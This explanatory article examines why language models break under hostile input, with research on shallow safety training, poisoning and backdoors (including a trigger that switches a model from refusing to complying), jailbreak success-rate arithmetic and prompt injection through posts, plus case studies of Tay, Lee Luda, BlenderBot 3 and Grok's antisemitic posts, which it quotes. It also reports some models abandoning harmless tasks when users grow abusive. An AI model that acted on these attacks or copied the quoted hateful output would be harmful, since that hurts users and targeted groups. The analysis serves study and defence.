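# Should a language model that a few offensive posts can break be deployed? Robustness to adversarial and abusive inputs

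## How a short text can make a language model misbehave

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on such models. Their developers train them to decline certain requests and to avoid toxic text, meaning insulting, hateful, threatening or sexually abusive language. This training usually works, but a few hostile sentences from a user, or a handful of offensive posts that a product pulls in from a website, can make a public model produce text its developer meant to prevent. Microsoft's Tay in 2016 and xAI's Grok in July 2025 are the best-known cases. Robustness is how reliably a model behaves as intended when inputs are hostile, offensive or unusual, and people disagree about how robust a model must be before the public can use it.

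### Prediction from context

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes the probability of every possible next token given its context, written P(next token | context). It then picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end. The context is everything available to the model at that step: the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions, then the conversation so far, any documents or posts the product has supplied, and the model's answer up to that point. A change anywhere in the context can change the probabilities of every token that follows.

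An offensive post in the context is therefore both material to comment on and evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. In much of the internet writing that models learn from, insults follow insults. The post also reaches the model through the same channel as its instructions. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace many security problems of language models to this sharing of one channel by data and instructions. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text that a visitor typed into a form.

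### What safety training changes

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of internet text, good and bad. People then write examples of ideal answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Next, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns their preferences, and the developer adjusts the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. These later stages make harmful continuations less likely, but they don't delete what the model learned in pre-training.

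*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) shows that safety training can change little beyond the first few words of a model's reply. Given 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B opened its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The same model before safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers made this earlier version begin each answer with a short refusal phrase, the most effective phrase cut the share of harmful answers to 2.1%, so a few opening words achieved most of the reduction that safety training provides. When they started the safety-trained model's answer with the first few tokens of a harmful one, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

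Qi and colleagues argue that training gives a model almost no chance to learn to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely begins a harmful answer during training, so training rarely penalizes what would follow. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by adding examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) aims for the same recovery at any point in an answer. The 2024 experiments used small models that are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current flagship models.

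A theoretical argument reaches further. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's output as a mixture of an ill-behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes α small. A text s in the context then reweights the two parts, by the ordinary rule for updating probabilities:

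new odds of P₋ = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

As an invented example, suppose α is one in a thousand and each sentence of a hostile text is four times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. Five sentences multiply the odds of the ill-behaved part by 4⁵ = 1,024, which makes them about even. Ten sentences raise its probability to 99.9%. If safety training cut α by a further factor of ten, two extra sentences would more than offset the change.

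Wolf and colleagues prove, within their framework, that if a language model has any probability above zero of showing a behaviour, some prompt will elicit it, with a probability that rises with the prompt's length. Under one further assumption, a system prompt meant to prevent the behaviour only lengthens the text needed to elicit it.

How much this proves about real products depends on the assumptions. The theorem requires the two parts to remain distinguishable by at least a fixed margin with each sentence. If a model has been trained on many calm replies to insults, hostile text might not make P₋ any more likely. The theorem also shows that a prompt that causes misbehavior exists, but not that it is easy to find in a given product. It covers only the model, not the safety classifiers (separate, usually smaller models that screen requests and answers) that many developers now add.

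### Typed, fetched or trained on

An offensive post can get into a model's output by three routes, and the remedies differ.

A user can type an offensive post into a conversation with the model. The post stays in the context and affects the model only until that conversation ends. An attacker needs what Vassilev and colleagues call "query access" to do this, and anyone with an account has it.

A chatbot can retrieve the harmful text itself. Many chatbots search the web, open documents or read the thread in which somebody has mentioned them, and whatever they retrieve is added to the context. A post can therefore cause a bad answer even if its author never uses the chatbot and the user asks an innocent question. Grok's posts of July 2025 are an example, because the chatbot copied the tone of posts it was reading.

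If a developer trains a model on such text, the effect becomes part of the model and reaches every user. Tay is the usual example of a chatbot that learned from the posts people sent it. Attackers can also plant text in the training data deliberately, and they need little of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 malicious documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

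Training can also make a model misbehave when nobody is attacking it. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four small models on real Twitter/X posts. One set of posts was short and very popular, and the comparison set was long and had no engagement. They then tested whether the models followed harmful instructions, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is worse. Both sets of posts raised Llama 3 8B's score, from 61.4 to 68.0 for the long posts and to 88.8 for the short, popular ones. The posts were selected for length and popularity, not offensiveness, so the result doesn't show what training on insults would do. Later training on clean data only partly reversed the general decline in the models' abilities. A typed or fetched post is easier to deal with, because an operator can clear the context.

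### Abuse and attack

Input is adversarial when someone wrote it to break the model, and abusive when it is hostile but wasn't written for that purpose. Much hostile text comes from people who are merely angry, bored or unpleasant. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, is adversarial. The two kinds differ in the sender's purpose, which the model has no access to.

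A public model will certainly receive abusive messages. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) cites a 2018 estimate that 5% to 30% of what users write to chatbots is abusive. It also describes a "yea-sayer effect", in which a chatbot agrees with a racist or sexist remark. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) tested public chatbots of the time, which were far weaker than today's, and found them prone to toxic replies when the input was toxic, and sometimes when it was harmless.

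Some recent models stop working on a task when the user is abusive. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*. A simulated user asked for help with harmless tasks such as coding or planning, in English and Chinese, and moved over five turns from neutral requests to sustained personal abuse. By the fifth turn, in 24 of 48 conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro had declared the exchange over without offering a way to resume it. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 15, and four models never did. Claude Fable 5 offered further help in all 48 conversations but visibly worked on the task in only 7, whereas Grok 4.5 kept working in 44.

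Whether such withdrawal counts as a failure depends on what the developer intended, since some deployed systems end certain abusive conversations on purpose. The scoring measured whether the model kept helping a hostile user. It had no category for a model that insulted the user back or agreed with the abuse, so it doesn't show how often models produce toxic text.

Adversarial and abusive inputs overlap in practice. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), where chatbots talked to people who had posted toxic comments online, 21% of conversations involved trolling or hostility, a category that included both cursing at the bot and attempts to jailbreak it. Testing separates the two more sharply. The catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues excludes failures that arise outside adversarial use, so a developer could test a model against every attack in it and still not know how the model behaves with a customer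 who is simply furious.

### Counting successes

The usual measure of fragility is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or forbidden requests that end in a harmful answer. These two shares can differ widely. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates, despite the name, generally give the share of forbidden requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, and that studies differ in how many attempts they make per request.

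Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison in which a newer attack method scored 89% and an older one 31% against the same model, because the newer method had 392 answers per request to choose from and the older had one. They then put 160 supposedly forbidden requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with no attack method, at a setting that made its answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a slightly different scorer.

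The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the scorer. In most studies, another model judges which answers are harmful, and it is sometimes wrong. If it flags a share TPR of the harmful answers and a share FPR of the harmless ones, a true success rate a is measured on average as TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time, but a judge that is 80% accurate on each produces measured rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

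Repetition has its own arithmetic. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A script can make a thousand attempts to break a model unattended, so even a low success rate per attempt can be unsafe. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 attempts, about 63% after 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and 95% after 3,000.

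Real attempts are not independent, though, and a single p is rarely right for every request. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. The formula described each individual request well, but the chance of success varied enormously between requests, and for most models a few requests resisted a very large number of attempts. The average p does not show this variation. If every request has p = 0.1%, a thousand tries at each will succeed on about 63% of them. If one request in a hundred has p = 10% and the rest have zero, the average is still 0.1%, but a thousand tries at each will succeed on just 1%.

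Dependence between attempts can raise or lower the figure. Attackers learn from failures and improve their wording. Within a single conversation, earlier turns also stay in the context and can affect later ones. In the abuse experiment by Guey and colleagues, unconditional endings appeared in none of the first three turns, in 4 of 384 fourth turns and in 62 of 384 fifth turns, although the wording also grew harsher along the way. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, one method that unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests, everyone who copies it has a success rate near 100%. A provider that monitors use can lower the figure by banning an account after, say, fifty strange requests or by fixing the vulnerability once somebody reports it. The formula is therefore useful as a warning that small probabilities add up over many attempts, but it poorly predicts any particular attacker's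 success.

### Two forms of the question

On a strict view, a developer should not release a model that can be easily broken, for example by a few offensive posts, whatever the model then outputs. On a graded view, the decision depends on how much harm the output could do. A rude reply to a rude user would count little against release, while usable help with a weapon would count heavily.

The strict form is attractive because a tester needs only one success to show that a model fails it. Showing that a model passes is much harder. To keep the chance of any break below 1% over a million independent attempts, the chance of a break on each attempt, p, would have to be under about one in a hundred million. A tester would need some 300 million attempts without a success to have 95% confidence that p is that low. Vassilev and colleagues note theoretical results implying that full robustness may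 be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions.

The graded form avoids that arithmetic, but someone has to specify which harms count, how likely they are allowed to be, and how much a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond what other tools already provide. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk, because it depends too heavily on the application.

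## Tay in 2016 and models that learn from posts

Microsoft built Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American woman, to study how software can hold a conversation, and launched it on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Anyone on Twitter could write to it, and it answered in public. Microsoft had prepared safe, canned answers for certain sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner at the hands of New York police in 2014.

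Within hours of Tay's launch, users got it to post racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. When one user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied "It was made up". Microsoft started deleting the worst tweets, then suspended the account about 16 hours after launch. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times.

A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, who headed Microsoft's research division, apologized in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that a coordinated attack by a group of people had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, but he did not identify the vulnerability. He also wrote that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious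 intent. Five days later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis, then got stuck posting the same sentence several times a second, and Microsoft took it down again.

### Did Tay learn its views from users?

Many of the inflammatory tweets from Microsoft's chatbot Tay came from a "repeat after me" function, which posted whatever text a user typed after that phrase. Copying text on request involves no learning, so the documented facts support a weaker claim than the usual one that Tay picked up its opinions from Twitter. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft built the function on purpose or it emerged from Tay's training.

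Tay's reply about the Holocaust did not repeat a user's words, and neither did some of its other offensive tweets. But a chatbot can produce such a reply because its training data contained similar remarks before the launch, because the user sent hostile messages before asking the question, or because it learned from earlier users, which is the explanation that made Tay famous.

Microsoft's own publicity encouraged that reading. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the promise on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", but the sentence went on to promise a more personalized experience. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. Personalization of this kind changes what one user sees, so it doesn't follow that one user's abuse changed the replies everyone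 else received.

To show that Tay learned from users' posts, someone would have to find that users who had sent nothing hostile got worse replies in the evening than in the morning. Screenshots of single tweets can't show this. eWeek described Tay as first parroting users and later generating offensive tweets of its own. Learning would produce that change, but so would users getting better at provoking it. The tweets don't express a consistent set of views either. On its second day Tay posted "i love feminism now", though some journalists suspected by then that Microsoft's staff were editing its replies.

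Tay also predates today's large language models, so it is poor evidence of how easily they break. It does show that hostile users can quickly find a weakness that a large company has missed, and that the weakness can be very simple.

### Lee Luda and BlenderBot 3

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in about three weeks, and over 80% of them were teenagers, according to The Korea Times (2021). Users then shared screenshots in which it claimed to hate Black people and called lesbians "creepy". It also said it would "rather die" than live with a disability. On 11 January 2021 Scatter Lab apologized and said it would suspend the service.

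Luda's prejudice was probably in the model from its first day, because its way of talking came from messages that people had sent one another on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app, before Luda existed. The South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech* puts the amount at 10 billion conversations, and The Korea Times puts it at some 100 billion messages between couples. The apology described Luda as "a childlike AI that has just started talking with people", as translated in PinkNews' *AI chatbot Lee Luda pulled after it started ‘really hating’ lesbians* (2021). That wording suggests that the people it met led it astray, and some users did steer it into sexual conversations.

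Those messages also caused a privacy scandal. Users of Science of Love, another Scatter Lab app, prepared a class action over the company's use of their data, and South Korea's privacy regulator opened an investigation, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Scatter Lab apologized for both Luda's hateful remarks and its own failure to tell people how it used their chats. Offensive output may therefore not have been the only reason the company withdrew Luda.

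Microsoft had withdrawn Tay, but Meta kept its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online after it gave offensive replies. The chatbot, which had 175 billion parameters and could search the internet, opened to the public as a demonstration on 5 August 2022. Over the first weekend, users circulated its offensive replies, including one that said Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich", as Fortune (2022) reported. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, called the replies painful but kept the demonstration running because, she argued, researchers can't build robust chatbots without testing them on the public. Meta did change some answers. When users later asked whether Jews control the economy, the chatbot claimed not to know and asked about their hobbies, according to Campaign Against Antisemitism's *Meta cleans up new chatbot*.

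In the defence that Meta AI (2022) published, Pineau wrote that users had given feedback on 260,000 of the chatbot's messages and flagged 0.11% of them, roughly 290, as inappropriate. This is weak evidence of safety because only a quarter of participants gave feedback, and a user who has set out to make a chatbot say something vile has little reason to report it. The percentage also counts a mildly rude remark and an antisemitic one equally.

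A better argument for Meta's decision is that the people who saw the offensive replies had accepted the risk. Users of the demonstration had to be over 18, acknowledge that the chatbot might make offensive statements, and agree not to provoke them on purpose. By contrast, Tay posted publicly on Twitter under Microsoft's name, and most of Luda's users were teenagers. The same kind of offensive text can do more harm to some readers than to others.

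BlenderBot 3 was also explicitly meant to learn from the public, but in stages. Meta planned to collect conversations and feedback, train the model on them, and then release the improved version. The replies that caused the outcry over the first weekend almost certainly came from the model as Meta had released it and anything it had found on the web.

Developers can discard hostile text between collecting it and training on it. Meta's technical paper, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), divides users into "helpers" and "trolls" and sets out a plan to filter the trolls' data before any further training. A companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), compared ways of doing this and found that methods that considered everything a user had done worked better than those that judged each message separately. A user who repeatedly gives wrong feedback probably isn't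 making honest mistakes, though a single error could be one. The approach also helped on real BlenderBot 3 conversations, for which paid workers judged who was a troll.

### How little text can change a model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After training, the weights stay fixed until somebody trains the model again. Several recent experiments have measured how little training text it takes to change a model's behaviour.

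The largest of these studies is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The researchers were trying to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. They chose a harmless behaviour, which was writing gibberish after the trigger.

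To detect gibberish, the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are improbable. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | context))

A perplexity of 50 means the tokens are, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely options. A backdoor counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

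Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in this study. The attack worked with 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the model's training data.

The researchers planted a more dangerous backdoor through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests but comply when the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

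These backdoors may not last. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives a commercial model's safety training. In its summary, Anthropic leaves open whether the result holds for larger models or for behaviours such as bypassing safeguards, which earlier work found harder to plant.

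The "brain rot" study by Xing and colleagues used much more text, with about 1.2 million tokens of Twitter/X posts in each training set. The short, popular posts had fewer than 30 tokens each, so there must have been about 40,000 or more. Reasoning declined along with safety. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 77.2% of a set of difficult school science questions before the extra training, 72.1% after training on the long, ignored posts, and 57.2% after training on the short, popular ones.

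The model's safety depended much more on the length of the posts it was trained on than on their popularity or quality. When the researchers separated length from popularity, training on short posts produced a harmful-compliance score of 89.8, against 61.2 for long posts. The scores were 71.2 for popular posts and 64.8 for unpopular ones. The researchers also had another model sort posts by quality, separating clickbait and conspiracy theories from better writing. Training on the bad posts raised the score from 61.4 to 84.4, and training on the good ones raised it to 83.8, so nearly all the damage in that comparison came from further training on tweets of any quality.

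Diluting the junk also helped. When short, popular posts made up a fifth of the training text and long, ignored ones the rest, the score was 68.6, almost the same as with no short, popular posts. When short, popular posts made up half, it was 89.0. Retraining the damaged model on 50,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, which had almost five times as many tokens as the junk, still left its score 17.4 points worse than the original model's.

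Microsoft reported in February 2026 that someone can deliberately undo a model's safety training with far less text. Its researchers fine-tuned 15 models with published weights, from several developers and with up to 20 billion parameters, and a single fairly mild prompt weakened the safety behaviour of each. The training used the prompt repeatedly and rewarded the model for complying. In Microsoft's most detailed example, the model became more willing to help with every category of harmful request in a standard test, including categories unrelated to the prompt. Microsoft says that current safety training still reduces harmful output in many real deployments.

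None of these experiments isolated offensive language itself. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, an informal post by a single author, tried to. It tested whether training on profanity causes emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour across many subjects after training on bad examples in one. The author had a model add swearing to factual answers about encyclopaedia topics while keeping the content the same, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 of them.

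The model became crude, but mostly in harmless ways. An automatic grader gave many of its answers very low marks, partly because it penalized swearing even when instructed not to. The author read the 75 lowest-marked answers and judged only ten clearly malicious. A comparison model, trained on polite answers, produced none. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from one small model and one person's judgement, but it suggests that learning to swear and learning to do harm are largely separate.

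### Who can get text into training

The poisoning attack on pre-training requires the least access, because anyone can publish a web page. The developer must then collect the page, fail to filter it out and train a new model on it, since the page can't change a model that has already finished training. The backdoor also has to survive the later stages of training, and somebody has to enter the trigger. Anthropic considers getting chosen text into a training set a bigger obstacle than the number of documents, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Poisoning the fine-tuning stage takes more access, because the attacker needs a way into a smaller data set that the developer has assembled, for example by working for a contractor that writes the examples.

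A person can reproduce the brain rot result only by controlling what a model trains on next and feeding it tens of thousands of posts with little else mixed in. A developer could do this to its own model by updating it on an unfiltered social media feed, but an outsider with a few accounts could not.

Microsoft's result requires retraining the model, which someone typing into a chatbot's public website cannot do. Anyone with suitable computers can download and retrain a model whose weights are published, so the finding is relevant to whether a developer should publish weights.

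A few posts on a public site do not change a finished model's weights unless the operator keeps training the model on what the public writes and filters those posts badly, as people commonly believe Microsoft did with Tay. Posts can still reach the model through its context, as they did with Grok in July 2025.

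## Grok in July 2025: a chatbot that copied the posts it read

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched the chatbot Grok in November 2023 and runs a public version of it on X, the former Twitter, which Musk also owns. Anyone on X can tag @grok in a thread and get a short public reply. Other people's posts in that thread are part of the context for the reply. For much of 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI later explained that the bot had been copying the extremist posts it was reading.

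### 4 to 12 July

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", without saying how. He had earlier said that xAI would retrain Grok because it had learned from "far too much garbage" (Ha, 2025, *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'*). He had also asked X users to send in "divisive facts".

Grok began giving strange replies almost at once. Fast Company (2025) reported that on Saturday Grok told a user that noticing propaganda and "anti-white stereotypes" in Hollywood films ruins them. Another user asked whether a particular group was responsible, and Grok pointed to "Jewish executives". The press had picked up this exchange by Sunday, according to The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*. eWeek noted that as recently as June, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the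 media antisemitic.

At 7:01 pm Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, xAI added lines to Grok's published system prompt, which The Verge described in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. One line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. At about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI also changed some code that runs before the bot answers.

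The worst posts came on Tuesday 8 July. Grok called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*, and named Adolf Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate". That afternoon it stopped giving text answers and produced only images, then stopped producing images too, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line, began deleting posts and said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

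On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, the same day and published a detailed explanation and apology on 12 July.

### Instructions to match the thread

xAI blamed the code change of 7 July, which was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the statement at length. The change had brought back a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones that xAI had retired, and these made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

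xAI said it had found the responsible lines by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see which ones matter. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the same thread.

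This is plausible, since an offensive post in the context already makes an offensive continuation more likely. An operator's instruction to reflect the tone of the post makes it more likely still, because the developer has trained the model to follow operators' instructions. A model that replied calmly in a thread full of Nazis would be disobeying the instruction, although the same instruction produces friendly replies in friendly threads.

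People outside xAI had already pointed out that posts on X could steer Grok. In February 2025 the software developer Willison (2025) described a demonstration in which somebody tweeted a made-up word and some instructions. Grok searched X when answering, so anyone who later used that word in a question got the answer the tweet's author had chosen. The answer was a harmless haiku, but Willison called X one of the most hostile environments he could imagine for this kind of attack.

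### From a troll's post to Hitler

The most widely reported thread began after floods killed children at a Christian summer camp in Texas, when an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg called the dead children "future fascists". *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that it was a troll account.

A user then showed Grok a screenshot of a woman in a video and asked who she was. Grok identified her as Steinberg, accused her of "gleefully celebrating" the deaths, and added "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say" (quoted in Maginative, 2025). "Every damn time" is an antisemitic meme used in response to Jewish surnames. The identification also seems to have been wrong. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from as early as 2021, and the woman in it appeared to have no connection with the account.

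When other users asked Grok to explain the remark about the surname, it answered that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism". Andrew Torba, the founder of a social network popular with extremists, drew attention to the posts, and a user commenting below him asked Grok to pick a 20th-century historical figure to handle "this problem". Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". When asked why Hitler would be effective, it described rounding people up and putting them in camps.

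Mirroring explains Grok's later replies better than its first one. By the time somebody asked about a historical figure, the conversation was openly antisemitic, partly because of Grok's own remarks. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, suggests that mirroring reinforces itself, because a model that has just produced such statements predicts what a writer of such statements would say next. This is the reweighting that Wolf and colleagues describe, with some of the evidence coming from the model's own answers.

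The Steinberg post was vile, but the part journalists quoted attacked white Christian children and had nothing to do with Jews. A bot that only copied its tone might have been cruel about the dead children or furious with Steinberg. The meme about surnames must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from other posts in the context or from the model's training. We can't tell which from screenshots. As thezvi points out, messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so even a screenshot that looks complete may leave out part of what the model was given.

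### What users asked for and what they didn't

Musk's remark about compliance fits many of the posts. NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust and that other users prompted it to write violent rape narratives. The questions about a historical figure and about who runs Hollywood were leading. People were competing to get the most shocking answer and sharing only their successes. Nobody has published how many attempts failed or how many ordinary replies Grok posted during the 16 hours, so the attack success rate is unknown.

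Users are harder to blame for the remark about Steinberg's surname, because the user had only asked who somebody was. News reports called some of the posts "unprompted". Grok normally replies only when a user tags it, so the word probably means that users got hateful replies they hadn't asked for. Such a reply is stronger evidence against a product than a provoked one, since it can reach someone who is using the product normally.

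A much clearer case came two months earlier, in May 2025, when Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that the state sponsors or organizes the killing of white people. One user asked whether a report of a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate, and the reply did not mention baseball. On 15 May xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. A change by one person inside the company was enough to cause these replies, without any hostile post.

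*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,098,394 posts from 182,707 threads involving Grok between March and early October 2025. An automatic toxicity scorer flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, and three people then read every flagged reply to see what had led to it. Grok rarely produced toxic text unprompted. Usually a user had asked it to play a character, or had been abusive and Grok had adopted the same style. In one thread, a user swore at Grok and used a slur, and Grok swore repeatedly while correctly explaining why a dead animal's feet twitch in boiling water.

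The scorer found no threats and no attacks on people's identity, even though the period includes 8 July. xAI had deleted many of the worst posts, and Migliarini and colleagues warn that such deletions make their rate a lower bound. They also sampled about half as many conversations in July as in most other months. A scorer of this kind could miss some of the worst replies, since "every damn time" contains no slur and is recognisable as hateful only to somebody who knows the meme. The collection is better evidence about Grok's ordinary behaviour, which included copying hostile users, than about the incident.

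### Was the language model at fault?

xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", in the wording quoted by NDTV. This could mean that xAI did not change the model on 7 July, only the instructions around it. Or it could mean that the model was sound, and that the same instructions would have had the same effect on any good model. The first is a claim about one evening's software update. The second matters much more for whether xAI should have had the model in public use.

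The private version of Grok supports the first reading. KEYT reported that users could still reach it on a separate tab after xAI froze the public account, and thezvi found no reports that it had behaved the same way. If both versions ran on the same model, which xAI has not shown, the difference must come from the instructions or the posts supplied to the public bot.

There is also experimental evidence that Grok's instructions strongly affect its answers. New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from a survey organization under system prompts xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt and blamed the left under the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, the changes to the prompt had moved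 its answers to the right on more than half the questions. A version for businesses, which lacked these instructions, was more neutral. But the survey questions didn't come with a hostile thread attached, and a shift to the right on economic policy is much less extreme than praising Hitler.

Musk's comments fit badly with the second reading. On 12 July, the day of xAI's explanation, he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a left-wing Grok and MechaHitler. He had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt", but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the underlying language model. He promised that the next version would be better.

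The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Musk was describing the general problem of giving Grok the politics he wanted, while xAI was explaining what had set off one incident. Bad instructions can trigger behaviour that a badly trained model was already prone to. But if Musk was right about the garbage, removing the instructions left the underlying weakness in place, and readers of xAI's statement had no reason to expect that.

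Several outside observers doubted that a system prompt alone could have done this. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was more likely. He told Engadget, in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, that if one system prompt was all that had kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, it was like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small change to a system prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism. He added that if the change did unlock this behaviour in Grok, it shows how loosely xAI had approached safety. thezvi was confident that the published line about politically incorrect claims would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

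All three made these arguments before 12 July, so they were judging the published line, not the instructions that xAI later blamed. Those instructions included one to reflect the tone of a thread, which is far more dangerous when the thread is full of Nazis. None of the three reported an experiment. Bicking's point still holds under xAI's explanation, because a well-trained model should be able to match a user's slang without adopting the user's view of Jews.

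The dates are stronger evidence against xAI's explanation. Grok had given its answer about "Jewish executives" by Sunday 6 July, more than a day before the code change that xAI blamed. That answer was milder than the posts of 8 July and was a response to a leading question, but something had already changed since June, possibly through the unexplained improvement that Musk announced on 4 July. xAI also called the instructions "deprecated", which suggests that it had used them on the public bot before, yet they had not produced a MechaHitler then. Either they had never been live in this form, or the model or the posts around it had changed since.

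Research on other models shows that a behavior can depend on both training and instructions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models that had picked up a Hitler persona through fine-tuning. With no system prompt, they identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of cases. A harmless instruction to be funny in role-play raised this to 69%, and another harmless role-play instruction lowered it to zero. A tester who saw only the last result would have missed the persona. The experiment doesn't show that Grok had similar training, but it does show that finding a trigger in the prompt doesn't rule out a problem in the model itself.

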